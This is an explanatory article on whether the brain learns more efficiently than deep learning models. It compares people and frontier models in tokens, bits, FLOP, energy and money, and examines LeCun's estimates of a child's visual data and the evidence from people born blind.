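# Is the brain's efficiency advantage over deep learning small or closing?

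## What does it mean to say the brain learns more efficiently?

Deep learning is the method behind today's leading AI systems. Engineers build a large network of simple processing units, feed it examples, and adjust the connections between the units until the network does a task well. People also learn from examples, but they seem to need far fewer. The efficiency gap is how many times as much data, computation or energy a model needs as a person does to reach a comparable ability. A data gap of 1,000 means the model needs a thousand times as many examples.

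Researchers disagree about how large the gap is, whether it is shrinking, and what it implies for the future of AI. They disagree partly about facts and partly about what to count, and both disagreements depend on how models and people acquire their abilities.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers cut the text into tokens, the units that the model processes. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for members of the US Congress, gives the example of "unbelievable", which may become "un", "believe" and "able". A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a trillion tokens come to roughly 750 billion words.

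The network consists of layers of connected units. Each connection has a strength, stored as a number, and these numbers (with a few other adjustable ones) are the model's parameters. They start at random values, and the untrained network produces gibberish. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, then repeats four steps:

1. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next.
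2. The training program looks up the token that does come next and computes the loss, a measure of the error. For one token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave it: about 0.7 if that probability was one half, about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.
3. A procedure called backpropagation works out how much each parameter contributed to the loss.
4. The program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to more text.

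The network learns rules of grammar and facts of history to the extent that they help it predict the next token, without anyone writing them in. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, this stage of training takes weeks or months, runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and covers billions or trillions of examples.

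Developers then refine the pretrained model, in part through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error with a reward signal. The model generates answers, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from software that checks the result. Every major general-purpose model now goes through reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, as contributors to the safety report wrote in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, noted in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* that one common technique has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might work through a textbook problem once or twice.

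Developers normally leave a model's parameters fixed after training. The model can still pick up a task from instructions or examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, but it loses what it picked up once that text is no longer in the prompt. "Learning" in a language model can therefore mean either a slow change of parameters over trillions of tokens or a quick adaptation to a page of text, and the comparison with people is very different for each.

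### How a person learns

A person has no separate training stage. The brain learns while it is in use, mainly by changing the synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, and it continues to do so throughout adult life. Writers on AI often loosely compare a synapse to a parameter. Words reach a child together with sights, sounds, touch and the results of the child's own actions. Children learn to speak without lessons, but *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) emphasises that each child needs explicit teaching to master reading. Writing is about five thousand years old.

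Children also choose some of what they learn by exploring and asking questions, while a model in pretraining gets whatever text its developers have collected. In theory, a learner who chooses well can learn from far less data. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* presents this argument but also raises a doubt about it, because the things children choose to look at do not seem especially informative.

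A newborn's brain also doesn't start entirely from random values, because evolution shaped its structure, its drives and its way of learning. How much of a head start this gives is disputed. Patel argues that a newborn cannot inherit as much stored knowledge as a trained model holds, because the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, of which one or two per cent codes for proteins, while the parameters of a frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given date) fill terabytes. He thinks it more likely that evolution found good settings and goals for learning, and that the learning itself happens within a lifetime. The genome's size does limit how many facts a baby can inherit, but it is weaker evidence about how useful the inheritance is, because a short set of instructions can still steer a learner towards the right guesses.

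Children's word learning also speeds up with age. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted a statistical model to parents' vocabulary checklists for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. The model assumes that each hearing of a word adds to a running total, and that the child says the word once the total reaches a threshold. An exponent, κ (kappa), determines whether later hearings add more than earlier ones. The odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to age raised to the power κ, so at κ = 1, doubling the age doubles the odds, and each hour of talk counts equally. The estimates from the five sets of records ran from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by more than 1,500.

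Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard, and found exponents close to 1, meaning the models learned at a steady proportional rate while the children accelerated. The result depends on parents' reports and on how well a curve fits, and it does not establish why children accelerate. Possible reasons are that older children process speech faster and use the words they know to work out new ones. If the result holds, human efficiency changes with age, and so does the ratio between person and model. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo.

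Brains and AI systems may learn too differently to be compared. *The New Associationism* (2026), a philosophical paper on what deep learning implies about human learning, concedes that the learning algorithms of AI systems have no known biological counterpart. The modest case for comparing people and machines is that they learn recognisably similar tasks, such as using language, playing chess and recognising new objects.

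### Sample efficiency and compute efficiency

Researchers measure efficiency by choosing an ability and comparing how much of a resource learners use to acquire it. Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs, and compute efficiency is how little computation it needs. Computation is counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The human counterpart of a model's training computation is lifetime compute, the estimated computation a brain performs from birth to adulthood. Energy use can also be compared, using a separate ratio.

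Whether a person or a machine learns more efficiently can depend on which ratio is used. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learns board games by playing against itself, surpassed human world champions after days of training, while a champion needs years of dedicated practice. But it needed far more games than a person does to learn. Current reinforcement learning needs a very large number of samples for each new task, according to the textbook *Learning to Play*.

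One resource can also substitute for another. A developer who trains a model on the same text several times gets more out of each word but uses more computation. For this reason, *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of ways to adapt AI systems to new tasks, treats comparisons between training methods as meaningful only if they report both data and computation. A claim that the brain is "a million times more efficient" has no definite meaning unless its author names the resource and the ability.

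Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that reduces the computation or data needed for a given ability. Economists and AI forecasters distinguish it from gains in what the best systems can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes a classification by Eth and Davidson in which reaching the same level with less computation is an efficiency improvement and mastering a new task is a capability improvement. The paper focuses mainly on the computation a finished model uses when it runs, because this determines how much work a given stock of chips can do. A method may need little computation to train but a lot to run, or the reverse, so reducing the computation needed to run a model is not evidence that models learn more like people.

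François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a learner acquires skills, relative to its prior knowledge and experience. Anyone who accepts this definition will see the data gap as a gap in intelligence, however much a model can already do. But the definition also requires adjusting for prior knowledge, which simple word counts don't do.

The term may also cover several abilities. The essay *35 thoughts about agi and 1 about gpt 5* lists learning to drive in a few dozen hours, inferring the rule of an abstract puzzle from two or three examples, settling into a new job, and spotting the trick in a hard mathematical problem. It leaves open whether these are one skill. Several of them depend on generalization, which means performing well on cases unlike those seen in training. A learner that generalizes well needs fewer examples because it can apply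 what it learns from each one to more cases.

### One observation and two opposite conclusions

The dispute usually starts with language. Children receive ten million to a hundred million words during early development, while developers often train large models on one to ten trillion, according to *Baby Scale* (2026), a study of models trained on the speech that individual children heard. The models therefore receive ten thousand to a million times as many words (four to six orders of magnitude more). *Baby Scale* attributes the difference to several likely causes, including model design, training methods and the type of data.

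Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, concludes that a far better learning algorithm exists and may need very little hardware, perhaps a single gaming graphics card even for training. Yarrow Bouchard (2025) concludes in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* that human-level AI is far off, because it requires learning quickly from little data and larger versions of current systems will not be able to do that.

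Both think that current methods lack something fundamental, but they disagree about how soon someone will find it and what will happen then. The size of the gap cannot settle that disagreement, because a ratio of a million describes how much data a better method might save and doesn't help predict how many years of research the method will take. Byrnes's guess about hardware also rests more on how much computation he thinks the brain performs than on how little data it needs.

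### Three sceptical claims

Other researchers doubt the premise that Byrnes and Bouchard share, or doubt that much follows from it. Their replies come down to three claims.

One objection is that the usual comparisons mismeasure the gap. The human total counts words but omits what a child sees, hears and touches, as well as whatever evolution supplied. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent about sixteen years seeing, moving and judging distances, whereas the network in the comparison may have started from random values. The comparisons may also treat different abilities as equivalent, since the leading AI systems pass licensing examinations in law and medicine, which no five-year-old does. Those who think the gap is real reply that deaf and blind people receive much less sensory data and yet reach normal general intelligence.

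Another reply is that the gap has been large but is closing. In-context learning lets a model use an unfamiliar notation after an example or two. Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, and algorithmic progress keeps reducing the resources needed for a given ability. Models already look close to people on some tasks if only the prompt counts as data, but not if the trillions of tokens used in training count too. Patel doubts that training itself has become much more sample-efficient, and credits most of the recent gains to more and better data.

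The remaining claim is that the gap matters little, because growing computing power already drives progress and a more efficient learner would add little. A company pays to train a model once and then runs many copies of it, so it can afford very inefficient training. This argument is most convincing for common tasks with plentiful data. Bouchard's objection concerns the rest of human work, where data is scarce or conditions change faster than anyone can collect new data.

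The claims are independent because they concern how large the gap is now, whether it is closing, and whether it matters. Patel accepts only part of the sceptical case. He thinks the gap is real, perhaps close to a millionfold in language data, and is not closing, but that it won't greatly hinder the automation of much office work. Someone else could think that fair accounting cuts the gap from a factor of a million to a factor of ten, but that the remaining factor is still important because a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. If the gap matters but is closing, that should hardly reassure anyone worried about rapid change, because AI would be gaining the ability that Bouchard relies on it lacking.

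These claims are independent unless fair measurement brings the ratio down to one, in which case no gap would remain to close or to matter. Otherwise, evidence for one claim gives little support to the others and sometimes weakens them. For instance, if more of the apparent gap turns out to be measurement error, less of its apparent closing can count as progress in learning.

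## In what units can a person and a model be compared?

The size of the efficiency gap depends partly on the unit. The comparisons below are all between an 18-year-old and a frontier model. For computation, energy and cost, the model is Grok 4, released by xAI in 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute, lists its training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The figures for Grok 4 are uncertain because xAI's public statements are vague, and newer models may have used more computation.

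### Words, bits, hours and actions

Tokens are the usual unit, because developers already count them and a person's words are easy to estimate. In his essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. He also assumes that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten to a hundred trillion tokens is 50,000 to 500,000 times the human figure, and Patel describes the difference as close to a millionfold. Counting each word as one token understates the human total by about a quarter, which hardly matters for a gap this large.

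The token count's bigger omission is all input other than language. The count also measures what a learner received, which may be more than the learner needed. Patel notes that deaf people who rely on signing and reading manage with far fewer than 200 million words. Models also read a great deal of text that contributes nothing to any particular ability. People look more efficient when measured in tokens than in any of the other units.

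Words, pictures and sounds can all be measured in bits. *Natural Intelligence* (2025), a paper on information processing in living things, estimates that language models' training sets hold 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bits. Patel's range comes to about the same if each token takes 16 bits to store. A common estimate is that the eyes send the brain about 10 million bits a second. If so, an 18-year-old has taken in roughly 4 × 10¹⁵ bits through the eyes while awake, which is more than the training sets hold.

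A comparison in bits therefore favours the model, but it counts repetitive input in full. Someone who stares at a wall for an hour receives 36 billion bits and learns almost nothing, and *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* dismisses raw sensory bit rates as meaningless for this reason. The result also depends on how sensory experience is converted into other units. Patel puts a person's sensory experience at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, so by his count the model uses 100 to 10,000 times as many.

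Years of experience are easier to picture than token counts. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025), which examines whether language models can stand in for a child learning a language, converts training sets into years of human exposure at 30,000 words a day. It equates 8.6 million tokens with 10 months and 90 million with 8 years. At the same rate, 10 to 100 trillion tokens equal about 900,000 to 9 million years. The conversion divides every token count by the same constant, so the ratio between person and model doesn't change.

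Other ways of counting hours give different answers. A person takes 72 times as long to reach 18 as a three-month training run lasts, so the model learns faster in calendar time. But Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, which is about 28,000 years for a single chip.

Actions, the attempts a learner makes, are a natural unit for skills that need practice. Reinforcement learning looks very inefficient by this count. That matters when attempts are slow or can break something, but less when they take place entirely in software, as many of a model's do. Counting actions also leaves out whatever a learner picks up by watching or reading, including everything a model learns in pretraining, when it takes no actions.

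### Computation, energy and money

FLOP are a useful measure of training because they can be converted into a number of chips and a price. The brain does not do arithmetic on real numbers, so its work has to be converted into FLOP, and estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. At a middle estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 18 years, and training Grok 4 took roughly 900 times as much. *Natural Intelligence* counts the chemical operations in all the body's cells and concludes that one person has more processing power than all the world's data centres. By that count, people would be less compute-efficient learners than models, although most of those operations just keep cells alive.

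The computation used to train frontier language models has, by Epoch AI's estimate, grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the human figure has stayed the same. The ratio of a model's total FLOP to a person's therefore rises quickly, even if each new model uses its computation more efficiently than the last.

Energy comparisons usually start from the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), a commentary by critics of the use of such models in linguistics, cites this figure and adds that only part of it is available for language. Over 18 years, 20 watts comes to about 3.2 megawatt-hours. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours, about 100,000 times as much. If the human total includes all the food a person eats, at 2,000 kilocalories a day, the ratio falls to about 20,000.

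*Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) gives a ratio of a million, supposedly after allowing for the different lengths of training. A gigawatt-hour is a million kilowatt-hours, but the brain uses under one kilowatt-hour in a single day. Over 18 years, a ratio of a million would require a training run that used ten times as much energy as Grok 4's. Energy use also depends as much on hardware as on learning, since a chip that did the same work with half the energy would halve the ratio without any change in the training method.

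Money is the unit that matters most to a company deciding whether to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that the hardware and power used to train Grok 4 cost $490 million, which excludes salaries, data and earlier experiments. Assuming that raising and schooling an American to 18 costs $500,000, excluding parents' unpaid time, the model cost about 1,000 times as much. But many people can use the same model, and $490 million spread over a billion sessions is 49 cents per session.

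The table divides the model's figure by the person's, so a ratio above one means the model used more.

| Unit | Person at 18 | Frontier model | Ratio | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits | 4 × 10¹⁵, eyes only | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 0.03 to 0.3 | *Natural Intelligence* for the model; 10 million bits a second for the eyes |
| Attempts per practice problem | 1 or 2 | Hundreds to thousands | About 100 to several thousand | Dwarkesh Podcast |
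| Tokens, senses included | Tens to hundreds of billions | 10 to 100 trillion | 100 to 10,000 | Dwarkesh Podcast |
| FLOP | 6 × 10²³ | 5 × 10²⁶ | About 900 | Epoch AI for the model; 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain |
| Money | $500,000 | $490 million | About 1,000 | Epoch AI for the model; assumed cost for the person |
| Energy | 3.2 MWh (brain) or 15 MWh (food) | 310 GWh | 100,000 or 20,000 | Epoch AI for the model; 20 watts or 2,000 kilocalories a day |
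| Years of language exposure | 18 | 900,000 to 9 million | 50,000 to 500,000 | 30,000 words a day |
| Tokens, language only | 200 million | 10 to 100 trillion | 50,000 to 500,000, or "close to a million" | Dwarkesh Podcast |

### What counts as training

Even within one unit, the comparison depends on when we start counting a person's training. Patel puts a teenager's driving practice at about 20 hours, but the 16 years before it contain about 93,000 waking hours, nearly 5,000 times as many. Using the larger figure, Patel still estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a person. Counting only the practice would raise that ratio to millions or tens of millions.

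The same problem arises with models. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a page from Wellesley College's computer science department, notes that a system can reach reasonable language ability without billions of tokens if it starts from a model that someone else has pretrained. A developer who adapts such a model with a thousand examples can truthfully report that it learned from a thousand examples. That count leaves out the pretraining, so it is comparable with the teenager's driving lessons but not with the teenager's whole life.

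Some published comparisons set parts of human learning against the whole of a model's. *More than MACs* (2025), a paper on brain-inspired computing, describes human learning at several timescales, from short-term memories formed in seconds, through hours of sleep and months of practice, to evolution. It then compares individual learning mechanisms in the brain with training whole models from scratch, which takes up to billions of watt-hours. The brain probably does use far less energy, but some of the contrast comes from this mismatch.

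Counting evolution can reverse the result. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that producing a capable person takes 20 years of food and the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*). Feeding each of those people for 18 years would take about five million times as much energy as the electricity used to train Grok 4. But models learn from text that some of those people wrote, so a fair count would include their energy on both sides. The genome, which limits what a baby can inherit, has about 3 billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four chemical letters and so holds 2 bits, which makes the genome about 750 megabytes (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes allows a full byte per pair). A model with 5 trillion parameters, Patel's rough figure for the frontier, takes up 5 terabytes at one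 byte each, nearly 7,000 times as much. At 16 bits a token, the genome equals about 375 million tokens, and adding these to the words a person hears cuts the token ratio by less than a factor of three. None of the units in the table measures how useful those inherited bits are.

### Which ability is held fixed

The ratio also depends on the ability chosen, and a frontier model covers far more subjects than any one person. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said GPT-4 knows "hundreds of times more" than any single human, Fortune (2023) reported. On this view, the trillions of training tokens should be compared with the data behind something like hundreds of educations, not one. If the model has 500 times a person's knowledge, and the data needed grows in proportion to knowledge, a token ratio of 500,000 falls to 1,000.

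The assumption that data needs grow in proportion to breadth is doubtful. Someone who has learned to read and reason needs less data for the second subject than for the first, and much of the web repeats the same material. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes more data of a kind already collected from data that covers new knowledge and skills. A model's breadth justifies only the second kind. Dividing by 500 therefore probably adjusts too far in the model's favor, though making no adjustment for breadth would understate its data efficiency.

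Hinton compares people and models by their number of connections. In an interview transcribed by Digital Scholarship, he said that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections against the brain's 100 trillion and yet knew far more, which suggested a better way of getting knowledge into the connections. This is evidence that models store knowledge compactly, but not that they learn from little data, because they had seen far more text than any person.

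A reader commenting on Patel's essay on the Dwarkesh site objected that people would do much worse than language models at predicting the next token. No known amount of experience would bring a person to a frontier model's accuracy at this task, so there is no ratio of human to model experience to calculate. The comparison works best for abilities that people and models both have and that can be tested the same way in both, such as understanding the grammar of a language.

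### Total or marginal cost

A learner can be measured by everything it has used so far or by what it needs to learn the next skill. The two can differ widely, because pretraining counts only toward the first. Including evolution in a person's total, or allowing for a model's breadth, can make the model's total look more reasonable, but neither explains why a model would need a lot to learn one more skill. Forethought expects that when AI systems first match people at AI research, they will be more knowledgeable and experienced than people but will still need much more data to learn a new skill. Patel makes a similar point about today's models, arguing that a pretrained model needs a hundred professors to learn another programming language, while an educated person doesn't.

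The marginal figure also depends on how a developer chooses to teach the model a skill. Putting the skill in a prompt may take a page of instructions, while building it into the model's parameters may take thousands of examples.

Altman proposed another comparison, the energy a trained model and a person each use to answer one question, and said AI had probably caught up by that measure. Epoch AI estimated that a typical ChatGPT query with GPT-4o, an older model, uses about 0.3 watt-hours. A 20-watt brain uses that much in 54 seconds, so the two are roughly equal if the person needs about a minute to answer. Newer models and harder questions may require more energy. The comparison is relevant to the cost of running AI, but it doesn't measure how efficiently either one learned to answer.

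### Checking a claimed ratio

A reader who meets a claim that people learn "a million times more efficiently" can ask:

- Which resource does the ratio count, and how did the author convert the human side into that unit?
- Does the human figure start with the first lesson, at birth or with evolution, and does the model's figure start at a comparable point?
- Can both learners do the thing in question, and does the model's total also pay for many other abilities?
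- Is the cost for everything learned so far, for the next skill, or for using a skill already learned?
- Are these amounts that the learners needed, or just amounts that they received?
- How uncertain is each side, and would the author's conclusion survive an error of a factor of ten?

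## How much data does a child take in through the senses?

Yann LeCun made the best-known attempt to measure the sensory data that word counts leave out. He ran AI research at Meta for 12 years and now leads AMI Labs, a start-up that trains models on video and sensor data. Sceptics about the data gap use his figures, but he draws a different conclusion from them.

### LeCun's calculation

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, compared a four-year-old with a large language model. The arithmetic has four steps:

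1. The model trains on 10¹³ tokens. At 2 bytes a token, that is 2 × 10¹³ bytes, or 20 terabytes.
2. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.76 × 10⁷ seconds.
3. The two optic nerves, which connect the eyes to the brain, have about 2 million fibres between them. At 10 bytes a second per fibre, they carry 20 megabytes a second.
4. Multiplying the rate by the time gives about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or 1.15 petabytes.

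The child's total is about 57 times the model's, which LeCun rounded to 50. In an interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he concluded that most human knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the world, and that models trained on text lack essential components of human-level intelligence. He still thinks people learn new skills far faster than machines do. Using his figures to show that children are not especially efficient learners is a separate argument, which assumes that a byte of vision teaches a learner about as much as a byte of text.

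LeCun's own figures make that premise hard to accept. At 20 megabytes a second, a child's eyes deliver the model's 20 terabytes in about 280 hours. His 16,000 hours work out to 11 waking hours a day, so a baby would receive more training data than the language model in less than a month, before it can reach for a toy.

### Lower rates and larger training sets

LeCun (2026) later revised these numbers in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University. He lowered the rate for each fibre from 10 bytes a second to 1, and raised the training set from 10¹³ tokens to 3 × 10¹³ and the size of each token from 2 bytes to 3. The child's total fell to 115 terabytes and the model's rose to 90 terabytes, so both are now about 10¹⁴ bytes. He made the same comparison on stage in Paris, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

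A June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, where Byrnes debated the author in the comments, corrected the 2024 estimate and extended it to age 12. The author took the rate per fibre from a 2006 study of guinea pig retinas by Koch and colleagues. Extrapolated to people, their measurements give about 10 million bits a second for a retina with a million output cells, or 10 bits a second per fibre. LeCun's figure of 10 bytes per fibre is eight times as high. The author also counted the second eye as adding only 20% to the first, because both eyes see largely the same scene. For comparison, the largest training sets that developers of open models have reported now hold about 40 trillion tokens.

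| | LeCun, 2024 | LeCun, 2026 | LessWrong post, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibres counted | 2 million | 2 million | 1.2 million, after allowing for overlap |
| Rate per fibre | 10 bytes/s | 1 byte/s | 10 bits/s (1.25 bytes/s) |
| Rate for both eyes | 20 MB/s | 2 MB/s | 1.5 MB/s |
| Waking time | 5.76 × 10⁷ s (age 4) | 5.76 × 10⁷ s (age 4) | 2 × 10⁸ s (age 12) |
| Visual data | 1,150 TB | 115 TB | 300 TB |
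| Text | 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 20 TB | 3 × 10¹³ × 3 bytes = 90 TB | 4 × 10¹³ × 2 bytes = 80 TB |
| Child's data divided by model's | 57 | 1.3 | about 4 |

At age four, the LessWrong figures give 86 terabytes for the child and a ratio of 1.1, close to LeCun's later result. Both versions give about the same rate, and the factor of four comes mainly from counting another eight years of the child's life.

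The post also gives a ratio of 15. A token takes up two bytes in storage, but much of English text is predictable, and a common estimate is that each character carries about one bit of information. A four-character token then carries 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks the training set to 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, against the child's 2.4 × 10¹⁵. The author considers this the better comparison because Koch's figure also measures information, not storage. But the one-bit estimate already allows for the way a sentence or paragraph makes later words predictable, while the retinal figure makes no such allowance for a child who sees the same kitchen every morning. The ratio of 15 therefore overstates how much more information the child takes in.

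The 10 bits per fibre is an average over very different cells. A review, *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses*, reports 21 bits a second for guinea pig cells with brisk responses and 13 for those with sluggish ones, with wide variation in both groups. Rabbit cells that responded to simple flashes of light sent only two or three. Koch's team found that sluggish cells carry most of the information because there are more of them, according to a summary quoted on the personal blog *TIL*. Applying the guinea pig figures to people assumes that human cells behave similarly and that each fibre sends independent information. Neighbouring cells often respond to the same edge or patch of light, so the second assumption probably makes the total too high. Even so, LeCun's original 80 bits a second is nearly four times the average for the brisk guinea pig cells, so he was right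 to lower it.

### Where along the route to count

Visual information passes through several stages before it can affect what a child learns, and each stage discards most of what it receives. An estimate of how much data a child takes in therefore depends heavily on the stage at which the data is counted.

The highest estimates count data at the eye's light receptors. *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, another forum post, assumes 130 million receptors each sending 10 bits a second, which gives 153 petabytes of visual data in 30 years. Its author offered this as a loose upper bound. After commenters objected that the retina discards nearly all of this data before it reaches the optic nerve, the author recalculated with 10 million bits a second and got about 0.8 petabytes.

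Estimated data rates are much lower deeper in the brain. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's internal activity, puts the flow of information at a million bits a second leaving the retina and only 10,000 reaching the input layer of the visual cortex. It also cites estimates of 100 bits a second or less for conscious awareness.

The table multiplies each rate by the 2 × 10⁸ seconds that a 12-year-old has been awake and compares the total with 80 terabytes of text.

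| Where the count takes place | Bits a second | Total by age 12 | Child's data divided by model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light receptors (*Data and “tokens”*) | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 32,500 TB | about 400 |
| Optic nerves (LeCun, 2024) | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 4,000 TB | 50 |
| Optic nerves (LessWrong post) | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 300 TB | about 4 |
| Optic nerves (*The restless brain*) | 10⁶ | 25 TB | 0.3 |
| Input layer of visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10⁴ | 0.25 TB | 0.003 |

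The ratio changes by a factor of more than 100,000 from the top row to the bottom, and no row is obviously the right one. The relevant learning takes place largely in the cortex, which is a reason to count the data that arrives there. But children inherit the machinery that compresses the data on the way, while a developer who trains a model on raw video has to spend resources on that step. Two estimates for the optic nerve alone differ by a factor of 12, enough to change whether a 12-year-old has received more or less data than a language model.

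Human behaviour carries information at a still lower rate. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) estimates this rate at about 10 bits a second, compared with around a billion for sensory input, and describes the ratio of about 100 million as largely unexplained. Because behaviour is output, its rate doesn't directly measure how much a person learned, but it does suggest that the brain's useful work involves a tiny part of what the senses collect.

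### Redundant input

One objection to raw bit rates is that they count repetitive input in full. Gwern Branwen's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that neural networks can represent an image with a few hundred or a thousand tokens, and that fairly small models learn to handle images and sound. In programs that generate images from text, the part that processes the text is often far larger than the part that produces the image.

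His figure allows a rough estimate of visual experience in tokens. If a child sees one completely new picture, equal to 250 tokens, every waking second, that comes to 50 billion tokens by age 12. A training set of 40 trillion tokens is 800 times as large, and it would still be 80 times as large if the child saw ten new pictures a second. One a second is probably an overestimate, because a child sitting in a classroom for an hour does not see 3,600 unrelated scenes. Patel's estimate of tens to hundreds of billions of sensory tokens by adulthood is in the same range, far below the 150 trillion tokens that the LessWrong figures imply at 16 bits each.

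Text is redundant too, but much less so than the visual stream. *On the efficiency of human intelligence*, a 2023 blog post, calculates that a three-year-old needs to take in only about 474,000 bits a waking second to match the training data of Llama 65B, a language model from Meta. It argues that this training data is also repetitive, because people on the internet write about the same few subjects day after day. Allowing for predictable text shrinks a token from 16 bits to about 4. Replacing the optic nerves' 12 million bits a second with one 250-token picture a second, or 4,000 bits, shrinks the visual stream by a factor of 3,000. The training text would have to contain hundreds of near-copies of every passage for the two corrections to cancel.

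LeCun gave a better reply when Lex Fridman suggested that language is already compressed. He agreed, but said that this was a disadvantage for learning. A system that learns by prediction needs data in which some parts help to predict others. A perfectly compressed file looks like random noise, so a learner can get nothing from it. Video is full of regularities, such as objects that keep their shape and fall when dropped, and LeCun expects a learner to find more structure there than in text.

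This works for regularities the learner has not yet mastered. A baby who watches a hundred cups fall may learn something about gravity, but the ten-thousandth cup adds very little. The reply also weakens the original comparison. If the value of data lies in its structure, neither 115 terabytes nor 90 measures what a learner can get from it, and the rough equality between them is a coincidence of how the data is stored. LeCun's case for training on video may well be right, but it doesn't depend on the number of bytes.

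### People who are born blind or deafblind

People born blind receive no useful visual data, so their abilities help show how much that data matters. Byrnes notes that blind and deafblind people are about as intelligent and competent as anyone else, except in tasks that directly need the missing sense. Patel makes the same argument in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay. Branwen is a little more guarded, writing that deaf and blind people do much worse at language tasks but that their fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, often remains normal.

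None of the three cites a study, and it is also uncertain how much sensory data a blind child loses. Byrnes estimates that more than 99% of sensory data is visual, but he gave the figure from memory and warned that the way it is calculated is controversial. If he is right, a blind 12-year-old has received at most about 3 terabytes through the other senses, and a training set of 80 terabytes is at least 27 times as large. The child would then have learned from much less data than the model, instead of more. But the LessWrong author guesses that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of the body's position together might double the visual total. On that guess, a blind child loses only half of the data and still receives four times as much as the model.

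Neither estimate uses measured nerve traffic for the other senses. *Data and "tokens"* attributes about 3% of its total to touch, and *On the efficiency of human intelligence* puts touch at 4 million bits a second, a third of the corrected rate for vision. Both count receptors in the skin, which probably makes their totals for touch too high, for the same reason as in the eye. If those touch figures are even roughly right, Byrnes's percentage looks too high, but blindness would still remove most of the bits.

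Helen Keller, the best-known deafblind author, lost her sight and hearing at 19 months. By then, at the corrected rate and 11 waking hours a day, her eyes had delivered more than 30 terabytes. People who became deafblind as toddlers are therefore weaker evidence about the role of vision than accounts of them usually imply, and people blind from birth are a cleaner test.

Even with these doubts, the argument seriously weakens the claim that a huge visual intake explains human learning. Some people have no visual input at all, yet their general reasoning is intact, so visual input cannot be a requirement for general reasoning. Estimates of how much data a person needs to learn language or mathematics should therefore leave out most visual data. Driving depends on sight, so a teenager's years of visual experience do count toward the data needed to learn it.

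The argument doesn't show that people could do without sensory experience altogether. A blind child handles objects, moves through rooms and hears where sounds come from, and may learn from this much of what a sighted child learns by looking. LeCun told Fridman that intelligence needs some grounding in reality, though a simulated reality might do. Blind people are consistent with that claim, since touch also grounds them in the world, but their example counts against measuring the grounding in bytes.

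### Models that learn from images and video

LeCun compares a sighted child with a model trained only on text. Byrnes objects that if the child's visual data counts, the images and video used to train frontier models must count too. He doesn't know how many bytes they would add, but guesses that it is a lot. LeCun's latest ratio is close enough to one that including them could easily reverse it.

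Video models give a firmer figure. V-JEPA 2 trained on a million hours of video, which is 62 times the 16,000 hours that a four-year-old has been awake and 18 times the waking hours of a 12-year-old. LeCun estimates that people upload another 16,000 hours to YouTube every 30 minutes. The apparent shortage of visual data in the original calculation comes from training only on text, and developers can fix it whenever they have the computing power.

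V-JEPA 2 represents video well and can help a robot plan simple movements, and LeCun credits the V-JEPA models with "some level of common sense" about physics. But he also says that today's robots come nowhere near the abilities of a cat. Per hour of watching, a child still learns more about the physical world. The comparison isn't exact, because the model watches clips that other people filmed and can't act on the scene, while a child can, for example by dropping a cup again. Some researchers have tried a fairer test, training a model on video from a camera that a child wore.

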